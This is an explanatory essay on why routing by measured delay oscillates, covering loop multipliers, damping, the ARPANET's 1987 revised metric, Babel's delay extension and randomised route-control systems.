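# Whether optimising a metric measured from a system's own traffic leads to oscillation and instability

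## How acting on a measurement can change the measurement

Many automated systems choose their next action using a measurement of their own operation. A router, the machine that forwards data through a network, can send packets over whichever link had the lowest delay a moment ago. A company can train a chatbot to give more of the kinds of answers that its users approved of last month. In both cases, the action then changes the measurement. Packets that crowd onto a fast link slow it down, and users who see more of one kind of answer may start to react to it differently. A feedback loop is an arrangement like this, in which an action changes the measurement used to choose the next action.

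Such a loop may settle, swing back and forth between two bad choices, or move in one direction until it hits a limit. The last two can happen even when every measurement is accurate and every component works as designed. The outcome depends on how strongly the system responds to the measured score and on whether the feedback is negative or positive. Feedback is negative when doing more of an action worsens its score, so the system does less of it, and positive when doing more improves the score, so the system does even more. A model with two links and a line or two of algebra covers both cases, and with some care the same algebra applies to servers, drivers, statistical predictors and language models.

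### Two links and a router

Suppose a router can reach a destination over two equal links, A and B. A carries the share x of the traffic and B carries the rest, 1 − x. Delay on each link rises in proportion to its load: it is d + sx on A and d + s(1 − x) on B, where d is the delay of an empty link and s is the slope. The difference, A minus B, is s(2x − 1). Once per round the router measures this difference and shifts traffic towards the faster link, by g times what it measured. Engineers call g the gain. One round is therefore

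x(t+1) = x(t) − g · s(2x(t) − 1).

At an even split the difference is zero and nothing moves. That makes x = ½ an equilibrium, a state that reproduces itself when the router acts on the measurement it yields. Away from the equilibrium, write e for the deviation x − ½. Then 2x − 1 equals 2e, and subtracting ½ from both sides leaves

e(t+1) = (1 − 2gs) · e(t).

Each round multiplies the deviation by the same number, the loop multiplier m = 1 − 2gs. The table shows A's percentage share of the traffic round by round for three strengths of response, each starting at 60% (a deviation of 0.1).

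| gs | m | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 60 | 55 | 52.5 | 51.3 | 50.6 | 50.3 | 50.2 |
| 0.8 | −0.6 | 60 | 44 | 53.6 | 47.8 | 51.3 | 49.2 | 50.5 |
| 1.2 | −1.4 | 60 | 36 | 69.6 | 22.6 | 88.4 | 0 | 100 |

With gs = 0.25, the router closes half the gap each round and the split gradually returns to even. With gs = 0.8, it overcorrects. Ten points of traffic needed to leave A but sixteen did, so B is now the slower link and the next correction is smaller and goes the other way. With gs = 1.2, twenty-four points leave, the new imbalance is larger than the old one, and the swings widen until A carries no traffic. From then on, all the traffic jumps from one link to the other every round. The router always moves traffic in the right direction, but it overshoots by moving too much. The border between shrinking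 and growing swings is at gs = 1, where m = −1 and a swing repeats at the same size indefinitely.

Many real routers cannot divide traffic so finely. *Routing in Data Networks*, a textbook chapter, describes two equal links with a cruder rule that sends all traffic in each interval over the link that carried less in the previous one. Each link then alternates between carrying all of the traffic and none of it. Milder and harsher forms of this oscillation occurred on the ARPANET, the research network that preceded the Internet. Oscillation can develop even when the traffic starts out almost evenly balanced. In the chapter's example of a ring of sixteen nodes, fourteen nodes send one unit each to a common destination, half of them in each direction, and a fifteenth sends a tiny additional amount. After three updates, all the traffic on the ring alternates between clockwise and counterclockwise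 from one round to the next.

Working software behaves the same way. *A delay-based routing metric* (Jonglez, Boutier and Chroboczek, 2014) extended the Babel routing protocol to prefer links with short round-trip times, then simulated two identical routes with limited capacity. Traffic filled one route, its round-trip time rose, the protocol switched to the other route, and the cycle repeated with a time constant of about five minutes. Babel normally caps the cost it assigns to a slow link; without the cap, the swings took less than a minute. On a real network of three nodes in France and one in Japan, the same software did not oscillate, because the test traffic was too light to affect the delays. The self-load effect, the change in a link's performance caused by the traffic moved to it, was close to nil, so there was no feedback to cause oscillation. The paper calls oscillation unavoidable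 in general once there is congestion. That seems right for a protocol that puts all the traffic for a destination on one route, but too strong for one that can split it, since the router in the table settles whenever gs stays below 1.

### Why a safe rule can turn unsafe as traffic grows

Real delay rises more and more steeply as a link fills, so s depends on the load, and the straight line is a simplification. In M/M/1, the simplest mathematical model of a waiting line, packets arrive at random at an average rate λ, and a single link sends them one at a time. Each packet takes a random time to send, and the link sends at an average rate μ when busy. The mean time from arrival to departure is 1/(μ − λ). For a link that can send 100 packets per second, this is 20 milliseconds when 50 arrive per second and 100 milliseconds when 90 do.

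As utilisation rises, the slope increases far more than the delay. The slope is 1/(μ − λ)², or 0.4 milliseconds per additional packet per second at 50% utilisation and 10 milliseconds at 90%, a 25-fold increase.

Even if the router's rule stays fixed, its stability depends on the load. Suppose the router moves one packet per second for every 4 milliseconds of measured difference. With both links half full, gs is 0.1 and m is 0.8, so the system returns to balance slowly and smoothly. At 90%, gs is 2.5 and m is −4, which is unstable. The change between these loads is abrupt, with overshoot starting when the links are about 78% busy and stability lost at about 84%. An engineer who tested the router at 70% would have found m at about 0.44 and seen no warning of this.

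Bertsekas (1979), in *Dynamic Behavior of Shortest Path Routing Algorithms for Communication Networks*, proved a related result for ring networks. A common remedy for oscillation in these networks is to add a constant, called a bias, to the measured delay of every link, which makes traffic prefer paths with few links. If the traffic-dependent part of the delay grows as the nth power of the load, doubling all traffic multiplies the bias needed for stability by 2ⁿ. So for any fixed bias, enough traffic makes the equilibrium unstable.

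Routing can become unstable even when extra load does not slow a server down. *Load balancing in parallel infinite-server queues with action delay via phase representation* (Abe and Phung-Duc, 2026) analyses two servers with unlimited room, where no job waits for another. A dispatcher favours the server with fewer jobs, and a parameter θ sets how strongly. Each job reaches its server after a random lag. Stability depends on the product of θ and the arrival rate per server, because the same routing bias diverts more jobs when more arrive. If the lag consists of two random stages, and the lag and service each last one time unit on average, the system becomes unstable when this product exceeds 9. The imbalance between the servers then swings wider at first, but stays bounded because the dispatcher can send a server at most all of the arriving jobs. If the lag is a single exponential stage, the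 model is stable at any arrival rate, so the shape of the lag's distribution matters as well as its average length. The total number of jobs in the two servers does not depend on θ, so an operator who watched only the total could not tell a balanced pair from one with large swings.

The same effect means that the earlier figure of 25 can be somewhat low. That figure applies to a router that moves a fixed number of packets per millisecond of difference. A router that moves a fixed share of the total also shifts more packets when the total is larger, so its gs grows by a factor of 45 between 50% and 90% utilisation.

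### The general rule

Any system that acts once per round on its latest measurement, and keeps no other memory, has the form

x(t+1) = F(x(t)),

where F stands for the whole round of measuring and acting. An equilibrium is a value x* for which F(x*) = x*. Close to it the curve of F is almost a straight line, and the slope of that line is the loop multiplier m. May (1976), in *Simple mathematical models with very complicated dynamics*, sets the rule out for insects that breed once a season, with x as this generation's population and F(x) as the next one's. Small deviations die out if m lies between −1 and 1. Below −1 they grow as widening swings to either side, and above 1 they grow in one direction.

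*On Governors*, Maxwell's 1868 paper on the devices that hold an engine to a steady speed, lists four ways a disturbance can develop: it can grow steadily, die away steadily, swing ever wider, or swing with shrinking amplitude. These correspond here to m above 1, m between 0 and 1, m below −1, and m between −1 and 0. Maxwell's machines act continuously, so his equations differ, but he reports behaviour similar to the router's. Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor whose regulating power he could adjust. As the adjustments made it correct the speed faster and faster, the governor eventually broke into a "dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk. Maxwell adds that such motion becomes more violent until the governor reaches the limit of its action, much as the router's swings grow until one link is empty.

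A multiplier below −1 means that swings will start, but how large they become depends on the shape of F further from the equilibrium. May's main example is x(t+1) = ax(1 − x), whose slope at the equilibrium is 2 − a. At a = 2.707 the multiplier is −0.7 and the population settles. At a = 3.414 it is −1.4, the same as in the router's worst run, but the bend in the curve limits the swings. The population alternates between about 0.84 and 0.45, on either side of the equilibrium at 0.71, rather than crashing from one extreme to the other. Beyond a of about 3.57, it can fluctuate without ever repeating.

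The two-link model needs positive feedback to get a multiplier above 1. This happens if A and B are servers that keep recent answers in memory, so that a server with more requests answers faster. The slope s is then negative, and m = 1 − 2gs exceeds 1. With gs = −0.25, m is 1.5, and a server that starts with 60% of the requests has 65% after one round, then 72.5%, then about 84%, and then all of them. This is runaway drift, in which the share moves away from the equilibrium without oscillating. In this model the sign of s alone determines which failure is possible, because m is below 1 when s is positive and above 1 when s is negative. In other loops, F can have a gentle upward slope, and positive feedback with m = 0.5, for example, amplifies each disturbance a little but still settles.

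### What damping can and cannot cure

Damping is any change that makes a system respond less, or more slowly, to each new measurement. In its plainest form the system works out its new state F(x) as before and then moves only a fraction a of the way there:

x(t+1) = (1 − a) · x(t) + a · F(x(t)).

The equilibrium stays where it was. The multiplier becomes (1 − a) + am, which is the same as

1 − a(1 − m).

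A loop with m = −3 overreacts badly. Damping changes its multiplier to 1 − 4a, so any a below 0.5 brings it back between −1 and 1. At a = 0.25 the multiplier is zero, and a small deviation vanishes in about one round. Lowering a further only slows the correction. At a = 0.05 the multiplier is 0.8, and removing nine tenths of a deviation takes about ten rounds.

Bertsekas derived the same formula for the multiplier by linearising the ring network with a router that acts on a fading average of past delays, with weight 1 − a on the old average and a on the newest measurement. A plain average over the last few rounds also works, but for m = −3 it has to span at least four. He recalls considerable concern at BBN, where he worked on the ARPANET's new algorithm, about how averaging would affect the algorithm, and believed that nobody had noticed the damping effect of averaging before. His analysis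 also confirms that averaging over too many rounds slows the return to equilibrium. Simply waiting longer for feedback, without averaging, tends to do harm. In a worked example in *Nonlinear Instabilities in Computer Network Dynamics* (2025), sending rates settle when feedback takes one round-trip time and oscillate when it takes ten.

The formula applies only where F has a slope, and an all-or-nothing rule jumps at the even split. Moving only a fraction of the traffic then makes the swings smaller but doesn't end them. If a tenth of the traffic follows the rule each round, A's share ends up alternating between roughly 53% and 47%. *Routing in Data Networks* finds this kind of damping in networks where each connection keeps its path for as long as it lasts, so only new connections go to the link that carried less. When connections last much longer than the interval between updates, the split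 stays near even. The chapter notes two drawbacks. Connections on a crowded link stay there for a long time, and an operator cannot shorten the interval at will, because frequent updates use capacity and a reliable measurement takes time.

Damping of this kind slows runaway drift but cannot stop it. If m is above 1, then 1 − a(1 − m) is above 1 for every positive a. With m = 1.5, the share that reached 100% in four rounds takes 33 rounds when the system moves only a tenth of the way each time. The extra 29 rounds may well be useful to an operator, but the share still reaches 100%. Stopping the drift requires changing the feedback itself, for instance by adding a penalty for popularity that grows faster than its benefit.

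### Settled, swinging or stuck

Oscillation and instability are different properties, though a system can have both. Oscillation means repeated swings to either side of an equilibrium, whether or not the swings grow. Instability means that small deviations grow. A loop with m = −0.6 oscillates and is stable, one with m = 1.5 is unstable and never oscillates, and one with m = −1.4 does both. The literature does not always distinguish the two. *Incentivizing Stable Path Selection in Future Internet Architectures* (Scherrer, Perrig and colleagues, 2020) defines stability on two paths as the absence of oscillation, meaning that the difference in load approaches some limit, so a network with all its traffic stuck on one path counts as stable. The paper uses a separate term, "stable at equal load", for the case where that limit is zero.

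Routing that stays stuck on one link can delay packets as much as routing that oscillates. In the two-link model, the average packet delay is d + s(½ + 2e²). Alternating between a 53% and a 47% share on a link adds almost nothing to the minimum. The load-dependent part of the delay doubles whether all the traffic switches links every round or stays on link A permanently. A large bias also prevents oscillation but can increase delay, though less severely. Once the constant bias outweighs the measured delays, every packet takes the path with the fewest links, regardless of congestion.

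A loop can settle where its rule aims and still perform poorly. Suppose link A takes 10 milliseconds at any load, while B takes 10 milliseconds times its share of the traffic. A router that equalises the two delays ends up sending everything over B, and the average packet takes 10 milliseconds. An even split would average 7.5. To find that split, the router would have to compare marginal delays, the total delay that one more packet adds for everyone. Bertsekas makes the same point about ring networks, but doubts that the loop would still converge. In the M/M/1 model at 90% utilisation, marginal delay rises 20 times as fast with load as delay itself does, so the router could use only a twentieth of the gain without causing larger swings.

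A feedback loop can oscillate even when its metric is exactly the goal, because the oscillation comes from the size and timing of the response. This problem is different from Goodhart's law, which holds that a proxy stops tracking its goal once people or machines optimise it.

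## The ARPANET's delay-based routing and its 1987 repair

From 1979, the ARPANET's nodes chose routes by measured delay, which the network's designers wanted to minimise for each packet. This worked well until traffic became heavy, when whole streams of packets began to swing from one link to another. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain the fault and the repair of July 1987. Both worked for BBN, the company that built the network's nodes. They kept the routing method and changed only the rule that converts a link's measured delay into its cost.

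### From queue length to average delay

An ARPANET node sent all its packets for a given destination over one outgoing link at a time, so it could move that traffic to another link but not divide it. Under the original method of 1969, each node kept a table of its estimated distance to every other node and exchanged tables with its neighbours every two-thirds of a second. A link's cost was its queue length at the moment of updating, plus a fixed constant. Queues change quickly at all traffic levels, so a single reading predicted packets' delay poorly. The costs also changed too fast for the tables to settle. Some packets travelled in persistent loops, and traffic oscillated between routes.

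Bertsekas recounts that engineers added this constant, the bias described earlier, on heuristic grounds after they saw severe oscillations. On his ring networks, a dividing point separates the nodes that send traffic clockwise from those that send it counterclockwise. If the metric for an empty link is zero, any initial movement of that point ends in the full swings of the sixteen-node example. The journal version, *Dynamic behavior of shortest path routing algorithms for communication networks* (1982), calls this "violent oscillatory behavior".

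A constant α on every link changes the outcome, and the loop multiplier shows by how much. Let r be the traffic that enters the ring per unit of length near the dividing point, and let S be the slope of delay against load, added up around the whole ring. If the dividing point is a small distance δ from equilibrium, an amount rδ of traffic is going the wrong way, and the costs of the two directions differ by rSδ. The next update moves the dividing point past the equilibrium until the two costs are equal. Each unit of distance adds α to one path and takes α off the other, so the point ends up rSδ/(2α) away on the opposite side. Hence

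m = −rS/(2α),

and the equilibrium is stable only if α is greater than rS/2. Since r and usually S grow with traffic, a constant large enough for the busiest hour swamps the measured delays in a quiet one. Bertsekas suggested a constant that grows with the total of all the delays reported in the network, and it performed well in his numerical experiments.

BBN replaced both the method and the metric in May 1979. Each node now measured how long each packet it forwarded spent in queueing and processing, then added fixed values for transmission (putting the packet on the line) and propagation (the signal's travel time). It averaged the total for each link over ten seconds. If the average differed enough from the last value it had reported, the node sent the new one to every other node. The required difference shrank with time, so every node sent an update at least once every 50 seconds. Each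 node held a complete map of the network with current costs, from which it computed its own routes using Dijkstra's shortest-path-first algorithm. BBN kept a constant as a lower limit on each link's cost, so that an idle line never appeared to be free.

Khanna and Zinky consider this system far superior to the one it replaced. Bertsekas believed that its averaging largely accounted for its stability in early experiments. Those experiments could not show how it would behave under mid-1980s traffic.

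### Why delay stopped predicting delay

Routing by measured delay assumes that the delay in the last interval predicts the delay after every node has rerouted its traffic in response. Only queueing delay depends on how busy a link is. In light traffic, queues are short, transmission and propagation account for nearly all the delay, and rerouting moves few packets, so the prediction is good however the nodes reroute. In heavy traffic, queueing accounts for most of the delay, and rerouting moves enough packets onto a link with a low reported delay to build a queue there and empty the queue on another link, so the reported delays become wrong.

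Khanna and Zinky trace the oscillations to three features of the system. The first was the wide range of link costs. Among 56 kb/s lines, a heavily loaded line could cost 20 times as much as a lightly loaded one. In a network that also had 9.6 kb/s lines, a busy slow line could cost 127 times as much as a lightly loaded fast one, so a node might send traffic over a hundred fast links to avoid a single slow one. At such a cost, a link could lose all its traffic. The second was that nothing limited how far a link's cost could change between reports, so a link could go from the best choice to the worst within ten seconds.

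They also blame synchronisation. Nodes gave high priority to incoming reports and recomputed their routes at once, while reports were tens of seconds apart. Bertsekas had found that it helps stability if nodes send their reports at different times, as ARPANET nodes did. But nodes still responded to each individual report at almost the same time, so when the reported delay on a busy link jumped, all the nodes that used it moved their traffic away almost together.

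An example in the lecture slides for the University of Michigan's *Advanced Computer Networks* shows how a small difference in cost can move all of a node's traffic for a destination to another route. Node A can reach node E through B at a cost of 8, or through D at a cost of 15. When the delay on the link from A to B rises from 5 to 13, the route through B costs 16, and all of A's traffic for E moves to D to save one unit. The link's delay then falls to 8, which lowers the cost of the route through B to 11, and the traffic moves back.

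This behaviour wasted capacity on the ARPANET in several ways. If two links between the same two regions take turns carrying all the traffic, half of their joint capacity is idle at any moment. The overloaded link can also spread congestion to its neighbours. Packets take long, unnecessary detours, which occupy more lines. Large changes in cost trigger more reports, each of which takes up line capacity and makes the nodes recompute their routes.

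Staggering the recomputation to break the synchronisation would have required changes to the forwarding system and the packet header, which were outside the project's scope. An ARPANET packet carried only the identity of its destination, so its path depended on all nodes working from the same costs. If some nodes used old costs and others new ones, packets could circulate between them. Khanna and Zinky therefore left the synchronisation in place and tried to make each response smaller.

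### How cost moves traffic and traffic moves cost

To find out how much traffic a link would lose at a given cost, they used the ARPANET's layout and peak-hour traffic from July 1987. They gave every link the same cost, which they called one hop, and then raised the cost of one link at a time. A route leaves a link when a detour becomes cheaper, so if the best detour is k hops longer, the route moves once the link costs more than 1 + k hops. The network response map is the traffic that remains on a link at each cost, averaged over all links.

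As a link's cost rises, long routes leave it first, because they tend to have alternatives that are only slightly longer. The route between the link's own two ends leaves last, at an average cost of 4 hops, and no link needed a cost above 8 hops to lose all its traffic. The map is also very steep around one hop, because many routes have an alternative of equal length and a tiny change in cost can move all of them.

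The metric map, the other half of the loop, gives the cost that a node reports for a given amount of traffic. In the M/M/1 queue model, a link with utilisation u has 1/(1 − u) times the delay of an idle link, if propagation delay is negligible. The revised metric keeps the cost of a 56 kb/s land line at one hop up to 50% utilisation, then raises it linearly to three hops at 100%.

| Utilisation | Cost by delay, in hops | Cost by the revised metric, in hops |
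|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 4 | 2 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.6 |
| 95% | 20 | 2.8 |

In each round, a link's traffic determines its routing cost, and that cost determines its traffic in the next round. The equilibrium is where the curves for these two relationships cross. Khanna and Zinky found the crossings numerically because the curves are too irregular to solve algebraically.

Suppose a link would be 75% full if every link cost one hop. The delay metric gives it a cost of 4 hops, so the network diverts over 90% of its traffic and leaves it less than 8% full. The next reported cost is therefore barely above one hop, and more than 70% of the original traffic returns. With the revised metric, the same link costs 2 hops, loses less than 30% of its traffic and remains more than 52% full.

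Under the delay metric, a cost of 2 hops leaves enough traffic on the link to push its next cost above 2, while a cost of 4 lowers the next cost to about 1. The equilibrium, where the curves cross, must therefore lie between 2 and 4 hops, with the link at least half full. So the old metric had a reasonable equilibrium, but the routing overshot it. Under the revised metric, the equilibrium lies between 1 and 2 hops, which leaves more traffic on the link.

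The general stability rule explains why the delay metric overshoots and the revised one need not. The loop multiplier is the product of the two curves' slopes where they cross. The response map depends on the network's layout and traffic and is the same for both metrics, so a new metric can change only the slope of the metric map. At 75% utilisation, the cost rises by 0.16 hops per percentage point under the delay metric and by 0.04 under the revised one. At 90%, the delay metric's slope is one hop per percentage point, 25 times the revised metric's.

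But the multiplier describes only small deviations. When Khanna and Zinky traced the delay metric at an offered load of 100%, it settled if it started close to its equilibrium value. If it started further away, the swings widened until the link alternated between overloaded and idle. They call this equilibrium "meta-stable". A network in this state can run smoothly for some time and then begin to oscillate fully after one larger disturbance, such as a new link coming into service. Under the revised metric, routing at the same load settled or swung within narrow limits.

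Their analysis considers one link at a time and assumes that traffic moving off that link does not noticeably raise the cost of the others. This is a good approximation for the revised metric, under which a link's cost is constant below 50% utilisation, but a weaker one for the delay metric, as they acknowledge. The analysis also assumes that the network as a whole has an equilibrium. Bertsekas constructed a network of two nodes and three links that has no equilibrium for some traffic patterns.

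### The revised metric line by line

The repair added a short function between the delay measurement and the report. Each node ran the function for each of its links every ten seconds.

The function first converts delay into utilisation by inverting the M/M/1 formula, assuming an average packet of 600 bits. Such a packet takes 10.7 milliseconds to send at 56 kb/s, so an average delay of 43 milliseconds, excluding propagation, implies that the line is 75% full. The function then averages this estimate with the previous average, giving each equal weight.

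A linear formula converts the averaged utilisation into a cost, with a slope and offset that depend on the type of line. A 56 kb/s land line has a minimum cost of 30 units, which counts as one hop, and a maximum of 90. Its cost rises from 30 at half load to 90 at full load, so the formula must be 120 times the utilisation, minus 30. Below half load, the formula gives less than 30, so the minimum applies.

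Before it applies these limits, the function restricts how far the cost can move. It allows a change of slightly more than half a hop between reports and suppresses changes much smaller than half a hop. Suppose a link has averaged 50% utilisation, at a cost of 30, and the next measurement implies 75%. The average rises to 62.5% and the cost to 45. The node reports this change of 15, which is exactly half a hop. After another interval at 75%, the average is about 69% and the formula gives 52.5. The change of 7.5 is too small to report, so the cost stays at 45. The delay metric would have doubled the link's cost in the first interval.

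A new link starts at its maximum cost, which then falls by about half a hop per interval, so the link attracts traffic gradually. Without this rule, the sudden appearance of an empty link with an apparently low cost could have set off oscillations elsewhere.

The cap on each change limits the size of the swings. Khanna and Zinky say that without it the revised metric would oscillate much more widely, though still less than the old one. The three-hop maximum also limits the swings, because the average link keeps some routes until its metric reaches four hops. The rule against reporting small changes mainly reduces the number of reports and the amount of computation.

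Khanna and Zinky credit the averaging only with slowing the oscillations, which again means fewer reports. Bertsekas's results suggest that it can also stabilise an equilibrium. By the damping formula, half-and-half averaging keeps an equilibrium stable down to a multiplier of −3 and reduces the constant needed on each link to a third. But the formula applies only when the response is smooth, and on the ARPANET ties between routes of equal length caused sudden jumps, which averaging can do little more than postpone.

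To reduce such ties, the designers set the limit on downward changes one unit below the limit on upward changes. Each full swing therefore leaves a link's cost one unit higher. Equally loaded links drift to slightly different costs, so fewer routes have an alternative with exactly the same cost.

Khanna and Zinky say that the maximum of three hops was a value judgement. They did not want traffic to go more than two extra hops to avoid one busy line in a network like the ARPANET, and thought that other networks might need other values. Traffic would therefore never move from a path of two 56 kb/s links to one of more than six. The routing cost of a fully loaded 9.6 kb/s line was now about 7 times that of an idle 56 kb/s line, down from 127 times, so some traffic was likely to stay on it. Satellite lines, which have a long propagation delay, cost up to twice as much as land lines of the same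 speed in quiet periods but the same when both were full. This kept packets off the satellite until the network needed its capacity.

In exchange, the network gave up the guarantee of shortest-delay paths in light traffic. The revised metric also could not help much where a few large flows made up most of the traffic. Changing a link's metric moves whole routes, so a single large flow either stays on the link or moves off it entirely. Splitting such a flow requires routing over several paths at once.

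### Before and after July 1987

BBN compared the network's peak hours in May, before the change, with those in August.

| Measure | May 1987 | August 1987 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic between nodes (kb/s) | 366.26 | 413.99 | +13% |
| Round-trip delay (ms) | 635.45 | 338.59 | −47% |
| Routing updates per line per second | 2.04 | 1.74 | −15% |
| Average path taken (hops) | 4.91 | 3.70 | −25% |
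| Shortest available path (hops) | 3.97 | 3.24 | −18% |
| Path taken relative to shortest | 1.24 | 1.14 | −8% |

The figures in Khanna and Zinky's table show a 15% cut in routing updates, although they write that it was 19%. The average time between a node's updates did increase by 19%.

Delay nearly halved while traffic grew, but the new metric does not account for all of the improvement. The shortest available path for an average message was 18% shorter in August. This figure does not depend on the routing metric, so either the network's layout or the pattern of who sent to whom had changed. The load on the lines is roughly traffic multiplied by path length. If the paths taken had stayed 1.24 times as long as the shortest ones, this load would still have fallen by about 8%, despite the extra traffic. On busy lines, where delay rises steeply with load, a fall of that size could noticeably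 shorten queues by itself.

Khanna and Zinky acknowledge that shorter paths explain part of the improvement, but they attribute most of it to the metric. Two measurements support them. The ratio of actual to shortest path fell, which means that packets took fewer detours. The daily number of packets dropped because of congestion also fell sharply just after the installation, even though traffic continued to rise, and a gradual change in who was sending to whom would be unlikely to cause such a sudden drop. Still, this was a before-and-after comparison on one network, carried out by the company that had designed the change. The paper also gives no calculation for its estimate that effective capacity rose by 25%.

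### Babel and the return of measured delay

By 2014, Jonglez and colleagues knew of no network that had used a delay-based routing metric in recent years. They suspected that congestion had moved from the core of the network to its edge, for instance to a customer's modem, where there is no alternative route. They measured delay because they worked with a distributed cloud whose nodes in France and Japan communicated through tunnels, and the Babel routing protocol counted each tunnel as one hop regardless of its length. If the direct link between Lille and Marseilles failed, Babel sent the traffic through Tokyo instead of Paris about half the time. Measuring delay easily distinguishes the two routes, but it also brings back the ARPANET's feedback loop.

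Babel's delay metric is much like the revised ARPANET metric. A router smooths its measurements of round-trip time, giving each new one a weight of about 16%. A link's cost is constant for round-trip times below 10 milliseconds, rises linearly between 10 and 120 milliseconds, and stays constant above that, which is called saturation. In the 2014 tests, the cost of a link ranged from 96 to 246, a ratio of about 2.6 to 1, close to the ARPANET's 3 to 1.

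Hysteresis generally means switching only when the alternative is better by a set margin, but Babel's version relies on time. A router keeps each route's current metric and a copy smoothed over several seconds, and it moves to another route only if that route is better on both. It therefore does not switch for a brief improvement, but it quickly leaves a route that fails altogether.

These rules lengthened the swings in the earlier simulation of two identical routes to about five minutes. While both routes were saturated, they had the same cost, so the router did not switch. But when it did switch, all the traffic still moved. On the ARPANET, a limit on cost also made the swings smaller, because each link carried many routes with alternatives of different lengths, and a moderate cost moved only some of them off the link. The Babel test had traffic for only one destination, so all of it had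 to move together.

*Delay-Based Metric Extension for the Babel Routing Protocol* (Jonglez and Chroboczek, 2024) specifies the design. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes Internet standards, issued it in September 2024 as a Proposed Standard, the entry level of its standards track. The specification recommends smoothing, saturation and hysteresis to anyone who routes by round-trip time. It warns that oscillation between parallel routes would deliver packets out of order, harming protocols such as TCP, which most Internet applications use to send data. In *RFC 9616 : Delay-based Metric Extension for the Babel Routing Protocol*, the network engineer Bortzmeyer (2024) says that people often cite delay as a criterion for choosing routes but rarely use it, for good reasons.

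Jonglez and Chroboczek accept that a router following their rules may use a poor route for seconds or even minutes after delays change. They consider this desirable in fixed networks but a possible problem where nodes move. An operator can make routing more stable by lowering the 120-millisecond threshold, but Babel can then no longer distinguish between distant links.

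## Networks and drivers that each switch to the path measured as fastest

BBN could repair the ARPANET by changing one function because every node ran BBN's software. On today's Internet, many companies choose paths independently. Drivers who follow navigation apps do the same on roads. Each company or driver wants the fastest path, and nobody controls how all the traffic is routed. Damping then works only if each participant chooses it or someone can enforce it.

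### Route control systems and two causes of oscillation

A company that buys Internet access from several providers can install an intelligent route control system, which measures the paths through each provider and moves the company's outgoing traffic to the one that performs best. Gao, Dovrolis and Zegura (2006), in *Avoiding Oscillations due to Intelligent Route Control Systems*, simulated many such systems sending traffic to one destination network with two or four incoming links. Each system sampled every path ten times a second, averaged the ten samples and then chose a path. Most commercial products of the time measured loss and delay, so the basic rule picked the path with the lowest packet loss and broke ties by queueing delay.

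A single system can oscillate under this rule because the rule ignores the load that the system's own traffic adds to a path. If its current path loses 1% of packets and the alternative loses none, the system moves its traffic to the alternative, then moves it back if the added load has pushed the loss there above 1%. In a simulation of two equal links with three fixed flows and one that could switch, the flow that could switch kept changing paths.

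Spare bandwidth, the capacity a path has left, shows how the path will perform with more traffic on it, which figures for loss and delay do not. It is also in the same units as the flow, so a system that measures it can use a rule that moves a flow only if the alternative's spare capacity exceeds the current path's by at least the size of the flow. For example, a 5 Mb/s flow on a path with 2 Mb/s to spare would not move to one with 4 Mb/s to spare, because the new path would then be 1 Mb/s short. The rule removes the feedback from the system's own traffic by comparing the paths as they would be after the move. With this rule, the flow in the simulation switched far less often and lost fewer packets.

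A system that switches to the path it measured as fastest does not account for what other systems are about to do. Suppose two flows share a path, and the second system decides a tenth of a second after the first. The first system measures more spare capacity on the other path and moves its flow. By then, the second has collected nine of its ten samples, all from before the move, so its average still shows more spare capacity on the other path and it moves its flow too. One second later, both systems move their flows back in the same way. Using only the latest sample would exclude measurements from before the move, but Gao and colleagues consider single samples too noisy to rely on.

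ARPANET nodes rerouted together because they received the same report, whereas route control systems synchronise without a shared report because they measure the same paths over nearly the same second. In another simulation, each of two links started with ten flows that could switch and ten that could not. The systems' decision times were spread over the whole second, but the traffic swung from one link to the other and back every two seconds.

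### Randomness as damping

In their simplest remedy for synchronisation, a system that finds a better path moves to it only with probability P. In a variant, that probability is 0.95 when the difference between the paths is large and 0.05 when it is small. Two other versions randomise the interval between decisions or add a random pause after each move.

Gao and colleagues tested these rules with 100 flows. Flows that could switch made up 50% or 90% of the traffic, and the links' total capacity was 105% or 125% of the average load. All four rules cut packet loss at least tenfold compared with systems that always switched. Under the simplest rule, a flow switches with probability P when another link looks better. Loss was close to its minimum for any P between 0.001 and 0.1, and rose sharply above 0.2, because a higher P makes more flows switch at once. For example, if 90 flows of equal size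 can switch among four links, each link carries roughly 22 of them. If another link then looks better, about two leave at P = 0.1, eleven at P = 0.5, and all 22 at P = 1.

The number of moves also grew faster than P, because a higher P gives each system more chances to move and also creates larger imbalances, which prompt more moves. The paper calls this a positive feedback loop, but the underlying feedback is still negative, and a higher P makes each correction overshoot further.

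In these first tests, the average background traffic on each link never changed, so flows that never switched did almost as well as those with the best P. In a second set, a block of background traffic jumped between two links at regular intervals. When it jumped more often than every five seconds, systems that reacted quickly did harm, because the congestion had moved by the time they responded. With jumps every 5 to 30 seconds, P = 0.5 gave less loss than 0.05 or 0.1, but always switching still caused synchronised swings. At longer intervals, lower values of P did better again. To choose P well, a company would therefore need to know how long congestion usually lasts.

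Companies can adopt randomness at different times. When 5% of flows used P = 0.01 and the other 95% always switched, the randomised flows' loss rate was only about 40% of the others'. This is probably because flows that switch together overload every path they move to, while a flow that stays put shares a path with them only part of the time. Losses fell for both groups as the randomised share increased.

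### Greedy choice on old information

Some proposed Internet architectures let end users' devices choose the whole path for their packets. Scherrer and Perrig model this with two equal paths and a very large number of users, each with a negligible share of the traffic. A path performs worse as its load rises. Each user reconsiders their choice r times per unit of time on average, at moments spread evenly over time, using performance information that is T time units old. A greedy user always takes the path that looks better.

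If everyone is greedy, the traffic oscillates for every T above zero. Suppose path A is filling up and has just reached half of the traffic. From then on, B is cheaper, but users will see A as cheaper for another T. During that time they continue to leave B at rate r, so B's share falls from ½ to ½e^(−rT), and A's share peaks at

A_max = 1 − ½e^(−rT).

Then the users see the change and begin to leave A. Its share takes ln(2A_max)/r to fall back to half, and goes on falling for another T until they see that A has become cheaper. Half a cycle therefore lasts

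W = T + ln(2A_max)/r.

The swings get larger and longer as T increases. The table uses r = 0.3, so a user reconsiders every 3.3 time units on average.

| Age of information, T | Peak share on one path | Length of a full cycle | Time during which the dearer path looks cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53% | 0.8 | 51% |
| 2 | 73% | 6.5 | 62% |
| 4 | 85% | 11.5 | 69% |
| 10 | 98% | 24.5 | 82% |

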